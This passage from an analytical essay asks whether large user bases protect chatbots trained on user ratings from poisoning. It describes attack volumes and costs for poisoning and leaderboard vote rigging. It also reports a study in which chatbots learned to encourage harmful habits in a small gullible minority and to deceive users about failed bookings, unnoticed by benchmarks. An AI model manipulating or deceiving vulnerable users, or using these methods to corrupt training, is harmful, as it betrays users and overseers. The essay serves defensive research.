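The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can change the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs by several times. When Souly and colleagues reduced it by a factor of 16 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Llama showed the same pattern. When the learning rate fell during training, poisoned examples that came at the very end had little effect because the steps were by then very small.

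The way a provider handles additional data may even decide whether the count or the share matters. Models usually learn from batches of examples, and each step follows the batch's average. In the simplest form of training, the total push from m hostile examples that the model sees once each is roughly

hostile push = m × η / B

Here η is the learning rate and B is the number of examples per batch. If the provider keeps the batch size fixed, a larger dataset means more steps, and each hostile example changes the model as much as before. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama this way, with 32 examples per batch. If the provider instead keeps the number of steps fixed and enlarges the batches, tenfold growth in the data cuts the effect of the hostile examples to a tenth, so their share determines the effect. This protection disappears if the provider raises the learning rate in proportion to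 the batch size.

This is only an approximation. It implies that cutting the learning rate sixteenfold requires sixteen times as many hostile examples, but the GPT-3.5 experiment required 4.5 times as many. The effect of batches was also more complicated in the Pythia runs, where the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. The researchers suspect that the attack requires a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned data.

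Drawing a random sample of fixed size can protect a growing product more simply. If a provider draws 100,000 heart reactions from a million, of which a thousand are hostile, about 100 hostile hearts enter training. If the product grew tenfold and the attackers still supplied a thousand, only about 10 would. Growth would then protect the model even if training responded only to the number of hostile hearts, not their share. The protection is weaker if the provider deliberately keeps reactions on rare subjects, because it would also keep those from a hostile campaign on a rare subject.

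### An experiment on a real pipeline

A provider could settle the question for its own product by experimenting on a private copy of its training system. Staff would pick a harmless made-up subject, such as a fictional shoe, and submit ratings from test accounts through the normal interface. The provider would then train models on these ratings together with real user feedback, using its usual filters, sampling, learning rate and mixture of rewards, but would not release the models.

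The experiment would have to vary the hostile ratings, the competing ratings and the unrelated honest ratings separately. The three explanations make different predictions:

| Change to the data | If the count decides | If the share of all ratings decides | If competing ratings decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many unrelated honest ratings | Same effect | Much weaker | Same effect |
| Ten times as many competing ratings | Same effect | Almost the same | Much weaker |
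| Ten times as many of all ratings, including hostile ones | Stronger | Same effect | Same effect |

Both the number and the share may matter. For example, hostile ratings might have no effect below a minimum count, and above it their effect might depend on how many ratings oppose them. That would fit the findings that 100 poisoned documents failed and that a hundred opposing examples undid a backdoor.

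The provider should judge the models by their answers to open questions from people who know nothing about the campaign, because the MIT study found much larger effects in two-option tests. It needs roughly 430 answers from each version to distinguish a false claim that appears in 5% of answers from one that appears in 10%. Training runs differ by chance, so each condition needs several runs. Some runs should use a reward model and others a direct method, and a few should continue through later updates without hostile ratings to see how long any effect lasts.

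A provider that can run only one comparison should keep the number of hostile ratings fixed at a few hundred and raise the number of competing ratings from zero to several thousand. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Hillel and colleagues varied the number of competing ratings independently, and it is the number a provider could deliberately increase by asking more users to rate answers on neglected subjects.

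## Whether training averages users or learns to treat them differently

Honest ratings can offset hostile ones on the same subject only if the model gives everyone who asks about it the same kind of answer. But a chatbot's answer depends on its whole input, which may include earlier messages and stored notes about the user. If the model can tell two groups of users apart, training can teach it to answer each group differently. The larger group's ratings then no longer offset the smaller group's.

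### Why a small group may not be outvoted

Suppose many people ask a chatbot whether they can run on a sore knee. Of these, 98% want sound advice and 2% want permission. The majority approves of 90% of cautious answers and 20% of permissive ones, while the minority approves of 10% of cautious answers and 90% of permissive ones.

| What the model does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Advises caution to everyone | 88.4% |
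| Gives everyone permission | 21.4% |
| Advises caution to the majority and gives the minority permission | 90.0% |

If the model had to treat everyone alike, the majority would easily win. Treating the groups differently earns more approval still, and this is true however small the minority is. Let s be the minority's share of users, a and b the answers that the minority and majority receive, and R and Q the rewards that each group gives:

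average reward = s × R(a) + (1 − s) × Q(b)

Training can increase the first term without changing the second. The share s affects how much the first term contributes, but not which answer maximizes that term.

The incentive to learn a separate answer for a minority is weaker when the minority is small. Here that answer adds only 1.6 points to overall approval, so training might stop before the model learns to give it. The model also needs some cue to tell the groups apart.

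### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training really produces such a split. They built four settings in which harmful answers could earn good ratings:

| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy app | Describes a temptation, such as drinking or theft, and likes encouragement | To encourage the habit |
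| Booking assistant | Wants a booking, but cannot see that the booking software has failed | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice on actions | Hesitates over something harmful, such as skipping medication, and enjoys it if they go ahead | To play down the risks |
| Political questions | Asks for an opinion while hinting at their own | To agree, even with extreme views |

Language models simulated the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and a second model rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that behaved well in nearly all cases before the experiment.

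In each round of training, the current chatbot held a new batch of conversations, and the researchers ranked them by the simulated users' ratings. They treated the best sixteenth as thumbs-up examples and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, and discarded the rest. They then updated the chatbot with KTO, the method for single ratings, and began the next round with the new version. When every user rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters did the same.

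Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Susceptible users still rewarded encouragement, while the others wanted the chatbot to steer them away from the habit. Every conversation began with a stored profile of the user's age, occupation, history and character traits. The traits suggested that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

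Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice. In one example, two nearly identical profiles described a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The chatbot offered to explore the causes of his anger when the profile described him as open to feedback, but told him to yell more often when it described him as believing the chatbot infallible.

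The average ratings, out of 10, show how the majority affected the result. The last column combines these ratings for a population in which 2% of users are susceptible.

| Therapy chatbot | Susceptible users | Other users | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| After training on susceptible users only | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| After training with 2% susceptible users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

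When trained only on susceptible users, the chatbot learned behaviour that other users would have hated. When those other users were the majority, their ratings trained it not to behave that way with them, but it still did so with the susceptible minority. The majority's ratings may have slowed the learning, however, since ratings from susceptible users rose only about half as much as in the run without a majority.

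### Whether the selection favoured the minority

Susceptible users made up 2% of users, but they may have supplied a much larger share of the training examples. In most runs, the researchers collected 160 conversations per environment in each round and kept 10 from each end of the ranking. About three of the 160 would have involved a susceptible user. If all three were among the 10 kept from one end, they would have made up about 30% of the examples there.

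This probably happened to some extent among the lowest-rated conversations. Before training, susceptible users gave an average rating of 4.3, compared with 6.8 from the others, so their conversations were more likely to be in that group. Training on those conversations taught the chatbot to avoid the sensible advice it had given susceptible users. Williams and colleagues do not report how many of the selected conversations came from susceptible users, or whether they ranked both groups of users together.

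The result is therefore weaker evidence about a provider that samples conversations at random. But ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be skewed in the same way if users mostly rate answers that are notably good or bad. A dissatisfied minority would then supply more than its share of ratings, even if the provider didn't select for them.

A large user base may also make it easier for a model to learn about small groups. At ChatGPT's estimated volume, a group that gives 0.01% of the ratings would supply 250 to 1,500 a day. Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred examples or fewer can plant a backdoor when nothing competes with it. If learning about a group of users works similarly, a growing user base makes it easier by adding examples from every group.

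### Weaker cues

A profile that describes someone as gullible is an unusually clear cue. Williams and colleagues therefore tried four others, this time with half of the users susceptible:

- **Favourite colour:** Susceptible users' profiles mentioned red things and the others' mentioned blue ones. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the gullibility cue.
- **Clear differences in the opening message:** There was no stored profile, but the two groups wrote noticeably different messages. The chatbot again learned faster than it had with profiles.
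- **Subtle differences in the opening message:** The chatbot struggled to separate the groups from one message, but did better after a second.
- **Identical openings:** Only the user's later replies differed. The chatbot still learned the harmful behaviour, but often misjudged who would welcome it.

In the last two versions, about 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users were harmful. The mistakes with other users matter because they expose people to behaviour that their own ratings would have discouraged.

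These tests do not show that a model could single out a 2% minority from a subtle cue, and a rough calculation from the therapy ratings suggests that it would be difficult. Switching from the original behaviour to the fully harmful one gains 4.3 points with a susceptible user and loses 5.4 with anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the user is more than about 55% likely to be susceptible. Even a slight cue is enough to reach that threshold when half of all users are susceptible, but when only 2% are, the cue must be about 60 times as common among susceptible users as among others.

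Favourite colour met that standard because the researchers made it match the groups exactly. In the two hardest versions, harmful conversations were less than four times as common with susceptible users as with others. The majority's ratings would probably protect most of a 2% minority in those conditions, although a few conversations might reveal much more than the average one. Dilution therefore still works when the model cannot reliably tell the groups apart.

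### Why ordinary tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran their models on two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity. One sycophancy benchmark measures whether a user's stated belief changes the answer to a quiz question. The other measures whether feedback on a piece of work depends on what the user says about it. The toxicity benchmark measures how often at least one of 25 continuations of a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse:

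| Therapy chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. The benchmark questions did not include a susceptible user's profile, so they were unlikely to trigger the behaviour. A similar chatbot, trained with 10% susceptible users, warned a user with no profile against methamphetamine, but recommended the drug after the researchers added two lines about the user's dependence on the chatbot's guidance.

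Tests that include user profiles could catch such behaviour. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, uses profiles to write questions that contain false facts or exaggerated values, then checks whether the assistant goes along with them. This should help when the cue is obvious, but a tester would have little reason to check whether an assistant treats people who like red differently from people who like blue.

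A/B tests would probably have favoured the harmful chatbot, because both groups rated it higher than the original. Reading conversations at random is also unreliable, because a reviewer who read 100 of them would see two from the susceptible group on average, and none about 13% of the time. Complaints might not help much either, because the few people who receive the harmful answers tend to like them, whereas the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update reached users generally.

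### Attempts to prevent it

The researchers tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour, apparently in populations where every user was susceptible. They first added examples from two public safety datasets to each round of training. This made little difference to the therapy chatbot, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the benchmark scores, as the table's last row shows, so a provider could have concluded that the problem was solved.

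The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, check the conversations before training. The researchers tried a simple question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every case, and the benefits of the strict scale and the thumbs-down examples did not add together when the two were combined.

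In the therapy and political settings, the filters removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead. It told one user who wanted to see *Swan Lake* that its slower pace might not suit everyone. The filter missed many such replies, even though its instructions included the facts that users could not see error messages and that hiding an error was deceptive.

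### What carries over to real products

The simulated ratings were simpler than real ones. In one version of the therapy setting, the instructions told the rating model that a susceptible user would like the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend. The experiment shows what training does with such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. Real users are also less consistent, which would make the pattern harder to learn. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A more capable model might recognise subtler cues, but it might also start with stronger safety training.

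Studies with people support the idea that harmful answers can earn good ratings. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human evaluations learned to convince people that wrong answers were right. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The hidden objective raised people's odds of choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful. Neither finding shows that training on ratings teaches a model to single out particular users. Wen and colleagues' result is weak evidence on that question, since a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer.

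Other studies show that deployed models already respond to information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions designed to make them agree with users who had particular profiles. Placing the matching profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also increased it, while a long analytical text that wasn't about a person slightly reduced it. So part of the effect may come from having any personal context, rather than from matching the answer to the user.

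The effect also varies between models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model was poor at building profiles. Information about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1. These studies changed the models' input, not their training, so they cannot show whether user feedback caused the differences.

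*Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who sought advice from a chatbot every day for five days. Some used a chatbot with memory of earlier conversations, some used one that was given their survey answers, and others used one without personalisation. Several changes in how people interacted with the chatbots came mainly from repeated use, not from personalisation. So if a provider sees users of a memory feature becoming more attached over time, the memory may not be the cause.

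Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms whose operators publicly say they optimise for user feedback. The researchers suggest that such training could have contributed. But those platforms differed from others in many ways, and nobody has compared their chatbots with versions trained without the feedback.

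### Who a hostile group could harm this way

The susceptible users in the experiment were harmed as a result of their own ratings. A hostile group could use the same mechanism, but it could not both keep other users' ratings from diluting its own and change the model's behavior for everyone.

Suppose a thousand accounts have profiles that mention collecting red trainers, and all of them give high ratings to answers that praise a certain running shoe. The model might learn to praise the shoe to people who collect red trainers and answer everyone else as before. If the accounts looked like ordinary users, the model couldn't tell them apart, so any change would affect everyone who asked about running shoes. But honest users would also rate those answers, and their ratings would compete with the hostile ones.

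An attacker could avoid this trade-off by imitating the people they want to reach. If the accounts posed as older runners with diabetes, their ratings would compete mainly with those of the few real users who fit that description, and the false advice would reach exactly those users. This resembles a campaign on a narrow subject, except that it targets a kind of person.

Williams and colleagues suggest that users could, deliberately or by accident, train a model to behave harmfully only when it sees their profile. They did not test this with hostile raters. Hilel and colleagues wanted their false claims to reach all users. Their results were weaker on open questions, which may mean that the model partly tied the claims to the attacker's way of asking, but their experiments do not rule out other explanations.

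Harm can also spread beyond the context in which the model learned it. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot to give harmful advice on actions, it also began to lie about bookings. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks* found that models trained to deceive people on chosen topics were also more likely to produce hate speech and stereotypes. That training used examples chosen by the attacker, not ratings. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users showed no such spread, as its ratings in the other three settings hardly changed. The many ordinary conversations in its training may have helped confine the behaviour.

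### How a provider could find out

A provider could test whether feedback has made its model more sensitive to who is asking. Staff would take real questions, attach pairs of profiles that differ in one trait, and measure how much the answers differ. They would compare a version trained on user feedback with one trained on the same conversations and ratings, but with the profiles shuffled among users. If the answers differed more in the first version, training on the ratings had made the model treat those users differently. The provider would also need a version trained on randomly selected conversations, to see how much of the difference came from favouring conversations with extreme ratings.

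Answering the question about attackers requires test accounts on a private copy of the system. A few hundred accounts could share a harmless trait and reward mentions of a fictional shoe, while researchers varied the group's share of all users from 0.01% to 2%. If the shoe appeared only in answers to people with that trait, a hostile group could affect only the answers given to people who resembled it. If the shoe also appeared in answers to everyone else, a recognisable minority's ratings would have changed the model for all users.

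## Whether many accounts are many independent people

The dilution argument is based on the number of ratings and holds only if attackers supply few of them. But a provider sees only accounts, and one person may control hundreds of them. A thousand real people may also agree to rate the same way, and some people copy ratings they have already seen. In each case, the provider has fewer independent opinions than ratings.

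### One person with many accounts

Security researchers call multiple accounts controlled by one person or group Sybil accounts. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 Microsoft Research paper about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or share work. These networks keep each file on several computers so that one dishonest participant can't destroy it. The extra copies don't provide this protection if they are all on one machine that uses several names.

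Douceur asked how a participant could tell strangers apart without a central authority. One way is to give each stranger a puzzle with a time limit too short for one machine to solve two. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so someone with a hundred times that machine's power can pass as a hundred participants. And unless everyone takes the test at the same time, even a weak machine can pass it repeatedly under new names.

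Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't help much either. If each newcomer needs five members to vouch for them, an attacker with five accepted identities can admit as many more fake ones as they like. Douceur concludes that only a trusted authority can prevent such attacks under realistic conditions.

A chatbot company is an authority of this kind, since it decides who gets an account, but its usual checks have the weaknesses that Douceur describes. A CAPTCHA tests people one at a time as they sign up, so one person can pass it every day. A check by phone number depends on phone companies, which will sell one customer several numbers. One person can therefore hold many accounts without a false identity, just as the artist on a Berlin street used 99 phones without one.

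Extra accounts weaken dilution. If one user in 10,000 is hostile and everyone has one account, 0.01% of accounts are hostile. If each hostile user has 100 accounts, about 1% are. A cap on each account's contribution, which worked well in the simulations of federated learning, limits a person's total contribution only if extra accounts are hard to get. Douceur also expects the number of dishonest participants to grow with the system, which would remove part of the benefit of a larger user base.

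### Real people acting together

Identity checks don't stop manipulation by real people who each have one account. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, describes how a group of users of the message board 4chan tried in 2017 to lower the ranking of CNN's mobile app by leaving thousands of one-star ratings in Google's and Apple's app stores. He doesn't say how far the app fell.

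In such a campaign, many volunteers submit one organiser's opinion. Ordinary raters also influence one another, which makes their ratings less informative, but an organiser can also choose the subject of the ratings and the direction in which they push the model, and can time them to arrive just before an update.

Volunteers cost nothing, but someone has to recruit them, often in public where the chatbot's provider can read the appeal. They also lose interest. A burst of one-star ratings can hurt an app the same day, but the provider may not train on its chatbot's ratings for months. If the volunteers have stopped rating by then, honest ratings from the rest of the period dilute theirs. A movement whose members use the chatbot every day for years would not have this problem.

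### People who copy earlier ratings

In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published a randomised experiment testing whether people copy earlier ratings. It covered 101,281 comments over five months on a news site where readers vote on one another's comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The researchers manipulated ratings at random so they could separate the influence of a rating from the quality of the comment.

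Seeing an artificially raised rating made readers 32% more likely to rate a comment positively, and final ratings were 25% higher on average, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. The 32% is a relative increase, so a 5% chance of an upvote would become 6.6%. Artificially lowered ratings did not have the same effect, because other readers tended to correct them. The size of the effect varied by topic.

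Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, concludes that the final rating depends partly on which votes came first. On a site like this, honest readers who arrive later may add to a hostile upvote instead of offsetting it, contrary to the dilution argument. An attacker also has an advantage when promoting something rather than disparaging it.

Chatbot users normally can't see how others rated the same answer, so they can't copy those ratings directly. They may still copy opinions they see outside the product, for example in a widely shared post that ridicules a certain kind of reply. Early ratings can also shape later ones by changing the model itself. If a campaign teaches a chatbot to stop recommending a shoe, later users will rarely see that recommendation, so they will have few chances to give the honest approvals that could reverse the change. The 2013 experiment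 did not test this form of path dependence, which a large user base would not prevent.

### False reports to Gmail

Attackers have tried to distort Gmail's spam filter, which learns from users who mark messages as spam or report that messages in the spam folder are legitimate. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping to change what the filter classifies as spam. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

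Bursztein does not explain how Google caught the four attempts, how many accounts took part, or whether any attempt changed the filter. He recommends limiting how much each user contributes to training, comparing each new version with the previous one, and refusing to release a version that fails a fixed set of test cases. He does not say which of these measures, if any, stopped the spammers.

The attempts show that organised groups will try to manipulate user feedback even on a very large service when they can make money from it, but not that the manipulation works. Spammers may already own many accounts for sending mail, so a false report takes them very little effort and could be worth trying even if it is unlikely to work. A spam filter's decisions are also much easier to check than a chatbot's answers on every subject, because the filter makes one narrow decision about each message and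 its operator can check many of those decisions against known spam.

### What Tay learned

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a model that its users corrupted. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within 24 hours because it was posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. In an apology reported in the BBC's *Tay*, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

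Lee said that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed* pointed out that he didn't explain how the attack worked. Users could tell Tay to "repeat after me", and it would post whatever they wrote next. Many people believed that Tay also learned these phrases and reused them later, but Microsoft's apology did not confirm this.

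The other evidence is ambiguous. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay went from repeating users to writing offensive posts of its own. That is consistent with learning, but a chatbot can also answer a provocative message with offensive text without having learned anything that day. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which could describe simple repetition.

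International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the claim on Tay's website that the bot got smarter the more people chatted with it, which would make the experience "more personalized for you". So Tay may have adapted to individual users without changing its answers to everyone else.

If Tay mostly repeated what people told it to say, the incident has little bearing on training from feedback, because a phrase repeated on command does not affect the next user's conversation. Even if Tay did learn from users, the public accounts describe their messages, not ratings. Tay had also been online for less than a day, so the incident cannot show how well years of honest feedback would have protected it.

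### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Researchers have studied false votes in most detail on Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a public website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. A high rank brings publicity and customers, so companies have a motive to cheat.

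Two studies from 2025 simulated attacks on copies of about 1.7 million past votes. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, first tested whether a voter could recognise the anonymous models. Asking "Who are you?" identified the model's family more than 90% of the time. Because the site discards votes when a model reveals its name, they also trained simple software to recognise models by the words they used. With well-chosen prompts, it was right more than 95% of the time for most models.

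The simulated attacker entered prompts until the software recognised the target model, then voted for it. The number of hostile votes needed was small, but the attacker had to enter many more prompts because the target rarely came up:

| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | Hostile votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
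| 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The total number of votes on a site overstates how well honest votes protect any one model. The 3,127 votes that took a model from fifth place to first were only 0.2% of all votes on the site, but they equalled 6.6% of the votes that model already had. For the model in 129th place, 381 votes equalled 16% of its existing votes.

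Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that attackers can raise a target model's ranking even by voting in comparisons that don't include it. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote against a close rival can help the target. When attackers knew every model's identity and cast 20,000 votes, voting only for the target raised it about four places on average, while using every comparison raised it about ten. The target still rose five or six places when it appeared in none of the comparisons the attackers voted on.

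In a more realistic version, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker had to recognise models from their text. The average gain was five places with the voting records and three with only the published scores. The researchers also tested their software on answers from the real site, where it identified between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers from each of three models.

Honest votes that arrived during the attack did little to reverse it. Adding 100,000 of them to the idealised simulation reduced the attacker's gain by about one place on average. But this is a weak test of dilution, because they added less than 7% to the roughly 1.5 million votes the simulation started with.

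In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size more directly, starting with a public set of about 100,000 votes. Adding hostile votes equal to less than 2% of the total could raise many models by two or three places. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the number of hostile votes needed grew roughly in proportion. The site's main ranking has more than five million votes, so at the same rate an attacker would need up to 100,000. This supports the dilution argument, at least for a ranking. The result depends on the hostile share of the votes, so an attacker needs more hostile votes as the total grows, as long as the honest votes concern the same models.

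The same study includes an attack that needs no false votes. Supporters of a model choose prompts on which it does well and then vote sincerely. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added votes on prompts in Hungarian. Some ranks changed with only 500 such votes. A company that verified every voter's identity and sincerity would still count these votes, although they would misrepresent how the model performs for most people.

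### The operators' response

Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to Chatbot Arena's operators in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already had software to block bots, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users. It began adding logins and another test to tell people from bots. The researchers also proposed rejecting repeated prompts and looking for people whose votes differ from the usual pattern, although an attacker can avoid suspicion by voting normally whenever the target model isn't present. The operators said in the paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

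LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had published its method for identifying anomalous users. Outsiders can therefore check the method, but attackers can also practise against it. None of the three studies tried to rig the live ranking, so they don't show how well the site's defences work against a determined attacker.

### A ranking is not a training signal

A vote on Chatbot Arena changes a model's score but not the model itself. If the operators discover false votes, they can delete them and recalculate the ranking the same day, but a provider that has trained on false ratings would have to restore an older model or train again. The Arena studies don't show how many false ratings would change what a chatbot says.

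The comparison is still informative about voters. Hiding a model's name does not stop a motivated person from recognising it, so a company can't assume its own blind comparisons are safe from someone who wants a new version to fail. Developers may also later use the votes as preference data for training, as they can with the public collections of Arena votes.

### Campaigns against commercial chatbots

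As of October 2026, no provider or researcher has publicly confirmed a campaign that changed a commercial chatbot through its ratings. But users have organised to reverse a provider's decision. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many protested online, and the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. They succeeded through public complaints that OpenAI could read and answer, and there is no public evidence that they changed any model by coordinating their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

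The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that chatbots are safe from such campaigns. Companies have little reason to announce attacks they block, and they don't know about the ones they miss. People outside the company could also easily miss a narrow change, such as a preference for a particular shoe. But a campaign large enough to change a chatbot's general behaviour would probably attract attention, and none is publicly known.

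### The cost of accounts

Defenders of dilution can reply that accounts are not free. Huang and colleagues set out the cost of an attack in which an attacker takes N actions and the site allows m per account:

cost = (N/m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of the recognition software

If the site has no defences, an attacker needs only one account, and the main expense is the software, at about $440. If the site allows 100 prompts per account and the attacker needs 206,000 to reach first place, the accounts cost $2,060 at $1 each. If the site also rejects repeated prompts, the attacker has to prepare the software for each new prompt at about $2.20, which adds roughly $453,000. A company promoting its own model could avoid much of this expense by giving its answers a hidden mark that only it can recognise.

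Someone rating a chatbot knows which product they are using, so they don't need software to recognise it, and the main costs are accounts and labour. Suppose a provider counts ratings only from subscribers paying $20 a month and accepts ten from each account. If there are a million honest ratings, raising approval from 60% to 61% would take about 26,000 dishonest ones, which would require 2,600 accounts costing $52,000 in total. The campaign that overwhelmed 200 honest ratings of a shoe used 1,000 ratings, which would require 100 accounts costing $2,000 in total. Charging for accounts deters vandals and makes broad attacks expensive, but a company could consider $2,000 a small advertising expense.

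Bursztein considers limits a major reason for the active black market in accounts and internet addresses. A provider can still find bought accounts through any traces they leave, such as shared payment cards or similar timing.

Finding fake accounts does not always reveal who is responsible for them. Bursztein describes attackers who gave legitimate content fake approval, either to hide their own activity or to get innocent people punished. A shoe company could similarly frame a competitor by using obviously fake accounts to praise the competitor's shoes. If the provider then ignored all praise of those shoes, it would also discard honest ratings.

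### What providers could publish

LMArena (2025) releases part of its voting data so outsiders can audit the ranking. Chatbot conversations are too private to publish, but a provider could release counts without revealing what anyone wrote.

A provider could most usefully report how many accounts supplied the ratings used in each update and what share came from the most active 1% of accounts. If that 1% supplied half the ratings, a modest number of Sybil accounts could matter even on a product with a billion users. The provider should give the same figures for subjects with few ratings, since an overall figure could hide a subject on which 20 accounts supplied every rating.

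The developer should report how many accounts it excluded as fake or coordinated, and how well its checks work. Staff or outside testers could create accounts that behave like a campaign and see how many the checks catch. If the checks catch 80% of the test accounts and have excluded 4,000 accounts from actual campaigns, about 1,000 probably remain, provided that real attackers are no better at hiding than the testers. This estimate would undercount real people who join a campaign with their own accounts, so the tests should include volunteers who agree in advance to rate a harmless subject the same way.

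The provider could test whether such accounts matter by training two private versions of its model, one with the excluded ratings and one without them. It could then publish how much the two versions' answers differ on the subjects those accounts rated.

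## Whether better aggregation and filtering restore the protection

Account checks limit how many ratings one person can submit, but a provider still has to decide how to use the ratings that get through. It can give extreme ratings less influence when combining them, look for unreliable raters, or stop using ratings as a reward. Most of these measures work against a targeted campaign only if honest ratings on the subject outnumber hostile ones, and few of them reduce a bias that raters share.

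### Mean, trimmed mean and median

Suppose nine honest users rate an answer that recommends a little-known running shoe, giving it 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. Employees of the shoe company then add ratings of 10. The provider could take the mean, a trimmed mean that first drops the two highest and two lowest ratings, or the median, which is the middle rating.

| Hostile ratings of 10 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
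|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 10 |

The mean starts to rise with the first hostile rating. The trimmed mean excludes hostile ratings until there are three, when one 10 remains after trimming. With eight hostile ratings, it does worse than the mean because it also drops two low honest ratings. The median stays within the range of the honest ratings while honest users are the majority, but at ten hostile ratings it jumps to 10, the worst result of the three.

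Using the median rating instead of the mean helps most when hostile ratings are a large minority, such as a thousand against two thousand honest ones. It adds little when there are a thousand hostile ratings among a million honest ones, because the mean is already safe. It fails where a narrow campaign is most dangerous, when hostile ratings outnumber honest ones, such as a thousand against 200.

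Medians and trimmed means are less useful for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because no thumbs-up is more extreme than another. The median of these ratings is a majority vote, which gives the same result for 51% approval as for 99%. Trimming a tenth of the ratings from each end changes 60% approval to 62.5%, whether or not any of the ratings were hostile.

None of the three rules corrects a shared bias. If all nine honest users added two points because the answer flattered them, every rule would give 6 instead of 4. A median can make the bias worse. If 55% of users prefer the answer that tells them to run on a sore knee, the mean of their votes shows a slight preference for it, but the median is simply the majority's choice, so the narrow margin is lost.

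### Removing the incentive to misreport

Another advantage of a median is that a rater gains nothing by exaggerating. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain this way.

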